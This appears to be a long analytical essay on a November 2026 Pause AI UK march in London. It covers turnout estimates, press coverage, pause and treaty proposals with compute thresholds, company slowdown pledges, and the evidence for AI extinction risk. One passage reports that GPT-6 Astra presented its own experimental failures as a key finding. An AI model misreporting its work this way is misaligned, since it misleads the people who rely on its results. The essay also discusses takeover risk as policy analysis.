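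All four talked about the dangers of future, more powerful systems. At King's Cross many marchers had different worries, because half or more of that crowd had come through Pull the Plug. Four people are a tiny sample, and reporters choose whom to quote. Still, one would expect a narrower set of worries at a march that Pause AI UK organised without its February partners.

Hernández wrote that most of the marchers were young. Bir's three interviewees suggest at least some spread of ages.

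### Hundreds or a thousand

Published figures for the turnout fall into two groups.

| Source | Turnout | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Anadolu Ajansı, Turkish edition, 22 November | hundreds | its own reporter |
| Anadolu Ajansı, Albanian edition, 24 November | hundreds | its own reporter |
| TASS, the Russian state agency | about 1,000 | unclear |
| CiudadCCS, 22 November | close to 1,000 | no source given |
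| Auton AI News, 7 December | around 1,000 | no source given in its summary |

More outlets printed "hundreds" than the table shows, but all the reports of that figure go back to one agency, Anadolu. Haberler's *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026), on a Turkish news portal, has the same content as the Anadolu report under a different headline. It went online at a quarter past midnight in Turkey, 9.15 on Saturday evening in London. The next morning the Turkish newspaper site Güneş ran *İngiltere'de yapay zeka eylemi! Daha sert düzenlemeler istendi* (2026), which credits Anadolu and has the same opening sentence.

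The reports of 1,000 may also have a single origin. Hernández gave no source for the figure, and wrote that the marcher she quoted had spoken to "international media", so she relied at least partly on someone else's reporting. TASS is an obvious candidate, since it gave the same number, but it is unclear whether it made its own estimate or took one from the organisers. Two weeks later, Mills (2026) repeated the number in the summary of *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, an article about a different march (last row of the table).

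If the organisers supplied the turnout figure, they had an interest in a large one. Their record is fairly good, though, since Pause AI's press release in February gave a lower figure than Pull the Plug did.

The two descriptions do not strictly contradict each other, because a crowd of 900 is both "hundreds" and "close to a thousand". But in the same article, Çetinkaya also used "hundreds" for the February march, which had about 300 people at its busiest. Anadolu's reports are therefore compatible with either a crowd three times as large as February's or no growth.

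Marches are harder to count than rallies. An observer can estimate a crowd standing in a square by multiplying the area it fills by the number of people per square metre. A march has no fixed area because it stretches out, bunches up at crossings, and gains and loses people along the route. An observer who counts the rows passing one spot will miss everyone who left before that point or joined after it. A photograph is even less reliable if the back of the march is around a corner.

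These difficulties are more likely to cause small counting errors than large ones. If people walk six abreast with two metres between rows, 300 marchers form a column 100 metres long, which takes less than two minutes to pass at a slow walk of one metre a second. A thousand marchers form a column more than 300 metres long, which takes five and a half minutes. A reporter on the kerb could hardly confuse those two crowds, but could easily mistake 700 marchers for 900.

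A count can also measure either the peak, which is the number present at the busiest moment, or the total number who took part at any time. The total is at least as large as the peak, so organisers prefer it. February's march had a peak of about 300 and a total of perhaps 500, including the people at the discussion afterwards. Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) soon reported the larger number without that qualification, stating in its full headline that 500 people marched through London's technology district.

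If the 1,000 reported for November was also a total, and the same share of marchers was present at the peak as in February, about 600 people were there at the peak. This is a guess, but it would mean both agencies could be right. The published evidence allows for a peak of anywhere from about 300 to 1,000.

Anyone looking for a better turnout figure could mistake reports of two other London protests for coverage of this march. Pull the Plug held its own march from the same place on 5 December, as its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* had advertised, and reused the name of the joint march in February. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026), an Italian agency report of "hundreds" outside the BBC, is about the December march. The Chinese agency Xinhua carried an item from London on 21 November, but it was about an anti-war rally.

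### Do the protests double every seven months?

The turnout matters partly because it can be judged against an earlier scenario from *One year of PauseAI UK*, in which the group's protests double in size every seven months. Miller has not defended seven months as an exact figure.

A crowd that doubles every seven months, or about 213 days, would grow by a factor of 2 to the power of 266/213, or nearly 2.4, in the 266 days from 28 February to 21 November. Starting from 300, it would reach about 710 people.

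A turnout also implies a doubling time, which is the 8.7 months divided by the number of doublings between the February figure and the November one. The table lists the implied doubling times for three possible starting points and three possible turnouts.

| February figure | 400 in November | 700 in November | 1,000 in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (Pause AI's half of the peak) | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months |
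| 300 (peak) | 21 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 500 (total for the day) | shrinking | 18 months | 9 months |

Whether the claim holds therefore depends on which numbers are used. A turnout of a thousand would mean growth well ahead of the scenario if compared with February's peak, but somewhat behind it if compared with February's total. "Hundreds" is consistent with anything from a doubling every few months to a decline.

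The choice of starting point matters, however, because February's march was a joint one. If half of the 300 were there for Pause AI, as *One year of PauseAI UK* suggests, the seven-month rate gives an estimate of only about 360 for a march Pause AI held alone. If only a quarter were, as one participant guessed, the estimate falls to about 180.

Comparing the march with an earlier protest that the branch held on its own gives a similar answer. A few dozen people protested outside Google DeepMind's office on 30 June 2025. Even if there were 50, doubling every seven months would produce about 260 by November 2026. Anadolu's "hundreds" would suggest at least that many, so by this test the group's own following has probably grown at least as fast as the scenario requires. However, the earlier protest was on a Monday, and a Saturday march through the West End is much easier for most people to attend.

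The warnings from Anthropic's researchers in September complicate the test further. The seven-month rate was a guess about steady growth, made before Jacob Coxon's resignation. If tens of thousands of people signed up, turnout in November should have been well above the old curve. A turnout of 700 would match the scenario but still be disappointing, because it would imply that the best publicity the campaign had ever had did not increase turnout. A turnout of 1,000 would be about 290 above the curve, roughly the increase expected if 1 per cent of 29,000 new supporters came.

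When the scenario's final event, a march of a million people in Westminster, would happen also depends on the growth rate. Going from 300 marchers to a million takes nearly twelve doublings. At seven months each, the march would happen at the end of 2032. At the five months implied by a crowd of 1,000, it would happen in early 2031. A reader who commented on the review compared the scenario with a forecast that AI will outperform top human experts by February 2029. By then, turnout would be about 11,000 at the seven-month rate and a little over 40,000 at the five-month rate. Growth from 150 to 1,000 implies a doubling about every three months, in which case turnout would reach roughly 350,000 by February 2029 and a million by the middle of that year.

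If the forecast is roughly right, doubling every five or seven months is far too slow, while doubling every three months might be nearly fast enough. But the three-month rate combines the highest published turnout with a low starting point, and it includes whatever September's publicity added. To sustain that rate, the campaign would need more jumps like the one it reported in September, and would have to turn them into higher turnout at marches. It has also had only one large march to itself, which is too few to distinguish exponential growth from a one-off rise that autumn.

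### What the press made of it

Coverage of the march differed between countries. Çetinkaya's report for Anadolu Ajansı concentrated on regulation. He described activists asking for tougher rules in both his headline and his summary of the speeches, but he didn't explain that the group wants companies to stop training more powerful systems. Yet he translated the group's name with a Turkish verb that means "stop" or "halt", which is stronger than the English "pause". Miller values the name because it is hard to soften, but this report suggests that a reporter can keep the name and still soften the demand.

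British coverage of the September protest had done something similar. IBTimes UK summarised that demonstration as a demand for "stronger safeguards", though its headline led with the 10 per cent chance of extinction. Calls for tougher rules are familiar to news readers, and few governments would object to them in principle. Pause AI UK wants a halt to frontier training, which is a much more unusual demand, and a reader who sees only the call for safeguards would not know that.

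Bir's article, from the same agency as Çetinkaya's, reversed the emphasis. He opened with the call for a pause and focused on extinction, drawing mainly on the three interviews. He also linked the march to the July break-in at Hugging Face and to a warning from the United Nations' scientific panel on AI that safeguards might not keep up with the technology. The difference in emphasis may simply be due to timing, since Çetinkaya's piece appeared within a day of the march and Bir's two days later.

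Hernández's article in CiudadCCS gave the fullest account of the group's position. She explained frontier AI, reported that Pause AI UK wants an international treaty to pause the training of the most advanced models, and contrasted this with Britain's lack of an AI-specific law. Much of her article is about why anyone would protest in London. Citing a British government study from October, she reported that the country had 130,400 AI-related jobs in 2025, 51 per cent more than a year earlier, and that the sector earned £33.6 billion. Just over half of British AI companies have their registered office in London. Her article is useful for understanding the campaign but is weaker evidence about the day, because nothing in it shows that she was there.

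British reports of the march are hard to find, and none has turned up from a national newspaper or broadcaster, though some may exist. Reports of the group's earlier protests that year are easier to find. The February march drew British and American reporters and a hostile column in the Spectator. In September, IBTimes UK and Foot's local newspaper both ran articles on an event much smaller than a march through the West End.

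Each of those protests gave editors something new to report. February's was the largest protest yet about AI, and two rival camps marched together past the offices of famous companies. September's came a week after the most widely read warning the industry had produced. By late November that warning was ten weeks old, and peaceful marches between landmarks are common on Saturdays in central London. Foreign agencies have less need for novelty, because their London correspondents are there to send home pictures and short reports, and a crowd with placards outside the BBC provides both.

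Pause AI UK chose a route from the BBC to Downing Street, but most of the surviving reports were written for readers outside Britain, in countries including Turkey, Albania and Venezuela. This coverage was of limited use to the organisers, because marches put pressure on a government largely through the people who hear about them afterwards, and readers abroad cannot vote out a British MP.

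## What the marchers demanded and how a pause would work

Reports of the November march differ on what the marchers wanted, and each aim would require something different of the British government. Anadolu Ajansı reported that speakers wanted stricter rules for AI. Mills described a demand for "a formal moratorium" on advanced systems. Control by legislation falls between the two, but it is harder to trace to the speeches. Anadolu's reporter mentioned a parliamentary committee's call for an AI law and an independent regulator, but did not link it to anything the speakers said. In September, however, Foot had written that Pause AI UK wanted the government "to force tech firms not to develop the next generation" of AI, which it could hardly do without a law.

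Stricter rules would be the easiest to introduce because ministers would not have to wait for a new Act of Parliament. They could ask existing regulators to use their powers more firmly, or set tougher conditions for companies that sell AI to the government.

An Act of Parliament could turn voluntary promises like the ones Google made at Seoul into legal duties, with fines for companies that released a model without a safety report or withheld it from the AI Security Institute. Such a law would regulate how companies build and sell frontier systems in Britain, but would not necessarily stop them from doing so.

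A pause would require Parliament to ban AI training runs above a certain size in Britain, and the government to persuade other countries to do the same. British ministers can negotiate and sign a treaty on their own authority, but they cannot make the United States or China sign it. They usually need an Act of Parliament to enforce a treaty against companies in Britain.

Pause AI UK also supports some lesser measures, such as making developers more liable for the harm their systems cause. It thinks these are useful in themselves and expects them to make the group more credible with politicians. But a government could tighten its rules and pass an AI law without delaying the training of any company's next model.

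In February the marchers had addressed their demand to the heads of the AI companies instead. A chief executive can halt a training run the same day, without any law, but can restart it as quickly. Governments are slower, but they can force a company to keep to a pause after it has changed its mind.

### Pause AI's plan

The 9 October 2024 version of the international campaign's proposal, since revised, called for a summit of national leaders to agree a treaty that every member of the United Nations would sign (PauseAI, 2024). It also urged individual countries to immediately stop training the most powerful AI systems, above all the United States, where nearly all the leading companies are. PauseAI wants a global agreement because it does not expect any country to stop for long while rivals continue.

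The treaty would set up an international AI Safety Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A developer would need the agency's permission to train any model above a certain size. The 2024 text gives the example of a billion parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts). That is a low threshold, since OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion. After independent testers had checked the finished model for dangerous abilities, the developer would need permission again to deploy it.

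For systems more powerful than GPT-4, the agency would allow training only if their safety could be guaranteed. The proposal counts a system as more powerful than GPT-4 if it meets any of these conditions:

- it has more than a trillion parameters;
- its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication;
- its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

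By late 2026 the leading companies had systems far more capable than GPT-4. Read literally, the 2024 text would prevent companies from training new systems even as good as today's. It would not restrict narrow systems, such as software that recognises cancer in medical images.

The later version adds a veto, which would let a large enough group of countries block the deployment of a superhuman AI even if researchers learned to make it safe. Their grounds could include its instructions or the values its makers gave it. Pause AI UK justifies the veto by saying that countries that fear missing out on the benefits of AI could use it to bargain for a fair share, and that democracies could stop an authoritarian government from using such a system against its own people.

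The proposal does not specify how large the group must be. If a few countries were enough, the agency might never deploy anything, but if it took half the world, the countries most likely to lose out might be too few to block deployment. The size matters because Pause AI UK also wants the agency to take control of any superhuman AI before deployment and to be able to use it to enforce the treaty, and an agency with that power would need a strong check.

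Until then, enforcement would depend on tracking chips. Training a frontier system takes thousands of specialised processors, and factories in Taiwan make most of them, so inspectors could start by counting chips at the factories. PauseAI's proposal also includes inspecting data centres and chip factories, monitoring for unusual electricity use, tracing financial transactions and rewarding whistleblowers.

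### The draft treaty

Pause AI UK does not regard writing treaties as its strength, and it generally defers to other organisations on legal text and enforcement details, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four MIRI researchers, contains a full draft agreement with a commentary on each article. The researchers treat its numbers as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

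The draft sorts training runs by the amount of calculation they use.

| Type of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | no permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | only with approval and monitoring |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10^23 FLOP | banned |

The limit is lower for existing models because, by mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A treaty could not recall the downloadable models, but it could stop people from improving them much.

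The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in Pause AI's 2024 text and below the roughly 3 × 10^24 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. The ban limits computation instead because anyone with access to the chips can count the operations.

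To train a model in the monitored range, a developer would hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, and estimate how much computation the training would need. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, officials could stop the run. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

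The treaty would also require countries to register any chip cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, data-centre chips made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. These clusters would have to stand in declared buildings open to inspection. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would submit a register of its clusters, with the location, type and number of chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

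Scher and colleagues borrowed much of this from arms control. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. The researchers say such precedents suggest the measures are feasible but don't prove they would work for AI.

MIRI's draft treaty sets up a very different system of governance from the one Pause AI proposes. An Executive Council with only two initial members, the United States and China, would run the system by consensus, and either could veto decisions by the technical staff. Other countries could join the treaty but would have no vote on the Council unless its members admitted them. Pause AI, by contrast, wants groups of countries to be able to block the great powers. A campaign that adopted MIRI's text unchanged would be asking the British government to help create a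 body in which Britain had no vote.

### How long a thousand chips would take

An example with H100s gives a sense of the limits. At the precision the draft uses for counting, one H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that a developer gets half of that. A thousand H100s would then perform

1,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations a second.

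Dividing 10^24 by that rate gives about two million seconds, or 23 days. If the chips ran at full speed, they would reach the limit in 12 days. At the prices Scher and colleagues quote, a thousand H100s would cost about $31 million, a modest sum for a large technology company.

The same calculation gives the times for other clusters, again at half speed.

| H100s | To 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts) | To 10^24 FLOP (draft treaty's ban) | To 10^25 FLOP (Pause AI's 2024 limit) |
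|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | 40 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 2 days |

The top row explains the choice of 16 chips. The owner of the largest cluster that inspectors would not monitor would need four years to reach the ban's threshold. A company with 100,000 H100s would reach it within an afternoon, so the treaty would bind every serious frontier developer from the day it took effect.

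Developers can also use less precise arithmetic, which lets an H100 perform roughly twice as many operations a second. This would halve the times but would not let developers avoid the limit, because each operation still counts in full under the draft.

### China and hidden data centres

Opponents of slowing AI down most often point to China. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the American investor David Sacks had argued against a US regulator for AI, saying it would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints".

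This is a strong argument against a pause by one country, and the supporters of a treaty largely accept it. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft therefore makes China a founding member and includes export controls and sanctions against countries that stay out.

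The disagreement is therefore about whether China would sign. Supporters argue that signing would be in the Chinese government's own interest, because a superhuman AI nobody could control would threaten it as much as any other government. But Scher and colleagues conceded that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and that America would lose its lead under the deal. The argument depends on leaders in both countries coming to fear the technology more than they fear each other. Fudan University in Shanghai has published an analysis of Anthropic's call for a global pause, so at least some Chinese policy specialists are aware of the idea, but a university centre's paper doesn't show what the Chinese government would sign.

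A treaty may not need every country to join at the start. Holly Elmore, an American campaigner for a pause, thinks a treaty between the United States and China alone would be an improvement, because it would remove much of the pressure to race and other countries could join later.

If both countries signed, each would suspect the other of cheating. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty, Scher (2025) acknowledged that checking compliance would be difficult, particularly telling benign AI from dangerous AI. Part of the problem is that data centres would keep running existing systems during a pause, on the same chips that can train a new model, so inspectors would need to know more than where the chips were. The draft gives inspectors continuous physical access at first, and relies on researchers to develop tamper-resistant devices on the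 chips that would later do some of the monitoring.

A cluster that never appeared in the register would be harder to deal with. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a thousand of them need less than a megawatt before cooling, little enough to hide in an ordinary industrial building. They could finish three training runs at the limit between updates of the register. Customs records, informers or spies might still expose them.

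The low limit partly addresses this. At half speed, a thousand hidden chips would take more than six years to reach 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit. A cheat who wanted results sooner would need many more chips and much more electricity, which would be easier to detect. The draft treaty could therefore miss small violations and still prevent the ones that matter most, as long as a dangerous system needs that much computation.

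### Better algorithms

That condition may not last. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would produce a model as good as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. After four years, it would match one that takes 81 × 10^24 FLOP today, making the fixed limit extremely lax.

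Chip inspection would face the same problem. To stay as strict as a threshold of 16 H100s is now, the monitoring threshold would have to fall to about five H100s after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor people's personal computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were.

The draft has two defences. The head of its technical body could lower the limits immediately in an emergency, although according to MIRI's *Summary* the change would lapse after 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues admit that bans on research are normally a bad idea, but see no alternative, because limiting chips alone would still allow training methods to improve. They think governments could keep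 track of this research through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it.

This goes well beyond what most people at a march would mean by a pause. Pause AI's 2024 proposal had also suggested limits on publishing new training algorithms and possibly on improving computer hardware.

AI's growing role in research is another difficulty. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a study by METR, one of the groups that had investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR examined about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

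A treaty that counts human researchers would miss research done by machines. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if an AI system could do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. Their draft mostly leaves out such controls, which they expected to be more intrusive. METR's finding suggests that the problem is already close. It also casts doubt on the most appealing promise of a pause, that everyone could keep using the systems they have, because some of those systems might need restrictions too.

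### When a pause would end

Campaigners call the pause temporary but have not set an end date. The open letter of March 2023 asked for six months. Pause AI wants training to stay on hold until people know how to build more powerful systems safely and keep them under democratic control. In 2024 it also acknowledged that alignment may be impossible to solve, and said that in that case companies should never train such systems.

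Scher and colleagues are more specific, though they leave the details open. Their conditions for lifting the restrictions might include a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, an established consensus that the methods would work on superhuman AI, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. The researchers think five years might not be enough, and want governments to prepare for a halt lasting decades.

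A fixed end date would be simpler, but the pause would then expire whether or not anyone had solved the problem. Tying the end to conditions avoids this, but someone has to judge whether they have been met. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree before the limits could rise permanently, so either could prolong the pause for reasons unrelated to safety, such as being behind in AI. Supporters hope the pause would be temporary, but the public would be safer assuming it could last for most of their working lives.

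### What Britain could do alone

A British ban would cover Google DeepMind's staff in London, but the company could train its models in data centres abroad. The United States has far more direct power. In June 2026, the White House used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the newsletter *AI #173*, the order followed a dispute over a way of getting round one model's safeguards. Stopping people from using finished models is different from stopping a company from training new ones, but the episode is some evidence that governments have power over frontier AI when the companies are in their territory.

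Pause AI UK's case therefore depends on Britain's influence over other countries. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, and its AI Security Institute has experience testing frontier models, which an international agency would need. Britain will also host the G20 summit of major economies in Manchester in 2027. On 1 December, IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reported that the prime minister was urging world leaders to agree on global safeguards before the summit. Safeguards could mean much less than a pause. But the United States and China both belong to the G20, so Britain could at least propose a pause to the two governments that matter most.

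### Company promises and the antitrust lawsuit

While governments hesitated, the companies began to promise restraint. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier AI if necessary. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the letter within hours and since paused some training, which some people in the industry saw as a direct result of the letter.

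Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds frontier models, all said that month that AI development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) pointed out that any of them could in theory have slowed their own company at any time. Competition, profit and opposition from President Trump all discouraged this, so the proposals relied on companies acting together. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already been collaborating on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

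Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to act together. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrict trade. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, noted that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver from the government, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

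Public statements alone may be weak evidence, because the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies had agreed to slow down. Rivals who each decide separately to do so are not breaking the Sherman Act, even if they announce it in the same week. But the declarations that Pause AI sought in February, in which each company would promise to stop if all the others did, come closer to an agreement than anything quoted in the complaint. That gives the companies' lawyers a good reason to advise against them.

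The risk of a lawsuit is a weaker objection to what the marchers wanted in November, because a company that stops training to comply with a law has made no private agreement with its competitors. If anything, that risk is an argument for taking the demand to a government.

A company can also slow down on its own without antitrust problems, and on 30 November Anthropic announced that it was doing so. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) ("Two AI giants call for slower AI development on the same day") reported that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest, and would wait longer if the model did not meet its safety standards by then. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The same day, OpenAI proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety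 methods improved. It also disclosed that it had paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, which hurt its competitive position.

These are larger concessions than Pause AI had obtained from either company before, but they fall well short of its demand. Anthropic's delay was at least six weeks for one model, and the company itself would decide when the model was safe enough. OpenAI's moving limit resembles a pause in that developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each new threshold. But Pause AI wants an outside agency to judge those safeguards and have the power to refuse.

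On 8 December, AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reported that the two companies had begun publishing data on how fast their models were improving, but disagreed about the unit of measurement and when to slow down. Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) described the same disagreement. Without a shared unit, neither company could tell whether the other had passed an agreed limit. A ceiling on FLOP would limit danger only crudely, but both companies could count FLOP the same way.

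According to a headline beside AFP's article, Anthropic's boss, Dario Amodei, backed a global pause if China was included. The marchers at King's Cross had asked him for roughly that in February. Anthropic cannot meet his condition by itself, because only governments can bring China into an agreement.

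## The argument that advanced AI could cause human extinction

The marchers who spoke to reporters in November feared AI systems that do not exist yet. Their fear rests on an argument with four premises:

1. AI may soon exceed people at most intellectual work.
2. Nobody can yet ensure that such a system would pursue the goals its makers intended.
3. A system with other goals and enough power could disempower people or kill them.
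4. Competition stops any one company from waiting until someone has solved the problem.

The conclusion depends on all four premises, so a critic has to refute only one. The evidence from 2026 bears mainly on the speed of progress and on alignment. The step from a misaligned system to human extinction relies more on reasoning, because nothing like it has happened.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as the 50 per cent time horizon, meaning the time people typically take over tasks that a given model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a logistic curve to the model's successes and failures. In simplified form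 the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, the model succeeds four times in five only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

The day before the march, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. If horizons kept doubling at that rate, they would grow tenfold each year, reaching 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) by November 2027 and 2,700 hours (well over a working year) by November 2028.

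The exact lengths are much less certain than the trend. Most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates, as Faisal (2026) noted in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model's 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Horizons are growing so fast, however, that such an error would shift the date at which AI reached any given level by only about four months.

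A success rate of one half is also a low standard. It can be enough for a researcher who checks everything and discards the failures, but a business cannot send customers work that is wrong half the time. One contributor to the debate around Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* estimated that unsupervised commercial use requires between 95 and 99.9 per cent reliability.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, made the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be a bigger or smaller advance than going from 100 hours to 200, and whether progress looks exponential depends partly on the choice of scale. The time horizon is in units people understand, but it measures performance only on certain tasks. As The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) pointed out in April, METR's chart does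 not measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely a takeover is.

### Work that a computer cannot mark

Developers improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had recently sped up on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned in *Have AI capabilities accelerated* that the speed-up might not extend to work that is harder to check.

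METR's November tests included a few tasks of that harder kind. One required models to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas it had rated models "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

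Epoch AI ran a more realistic test, using its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored about 82 per cent against that standard, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 per cent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and miss the important findings.

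A score of 65 per cent does not mean that two-thirds of the job is done. In an October round with slightly older models, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Someone would have had to spot the mistake and redo the work. However, Epoch had already dropped the task of making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time. The best average score also rose from 65 per cent in October to 82 per cent in November, a large gain in a few weeks if the two rounds are comparable.

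AI agents also score low but are improving quickly on freelance work. The Remote Labor Index gives them real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video animation, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5 per cent to 15.8 per cent. This took eight months, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, which means the rate doubled every three months on average. Some of the gain came from better software around the models. The best agent still failed on about five in six projects.

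The AI companies' own records also suggest slower progress than METR's chart shows. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time on complex code for running models.

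Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal data with projections from METR's chart. At an 80 per cent success rate, Naam put the horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the projections were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections implied.

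OpenAI's figure of 46 per cent suggests a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two or three hours for its real research work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The horizon for real work would be only about a year behind METR's if both grew at the same rate, but if Naam is right that real work improves more slowly, the delay could be much longer and would keep growing.

Some sceptics think current methods can never produce human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models imitate reasoning but don't reason reliably. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks systems that learn mainly from text lack an understanding of the physical world. This view would be a strong reason to dismiss the extinction argument, but it has become harder to defend. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI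 takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. These results are hard to explain as imitation, though they are weaker evidence of judgement because mathematics is easy to check.

Forecasters who take AI seriously have also underestimated its progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member wrote that February's results made it no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. METR's November figure of 27 hours, from a harder set of tasks, only narrowly supports this.

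### AI that speeds up AI research

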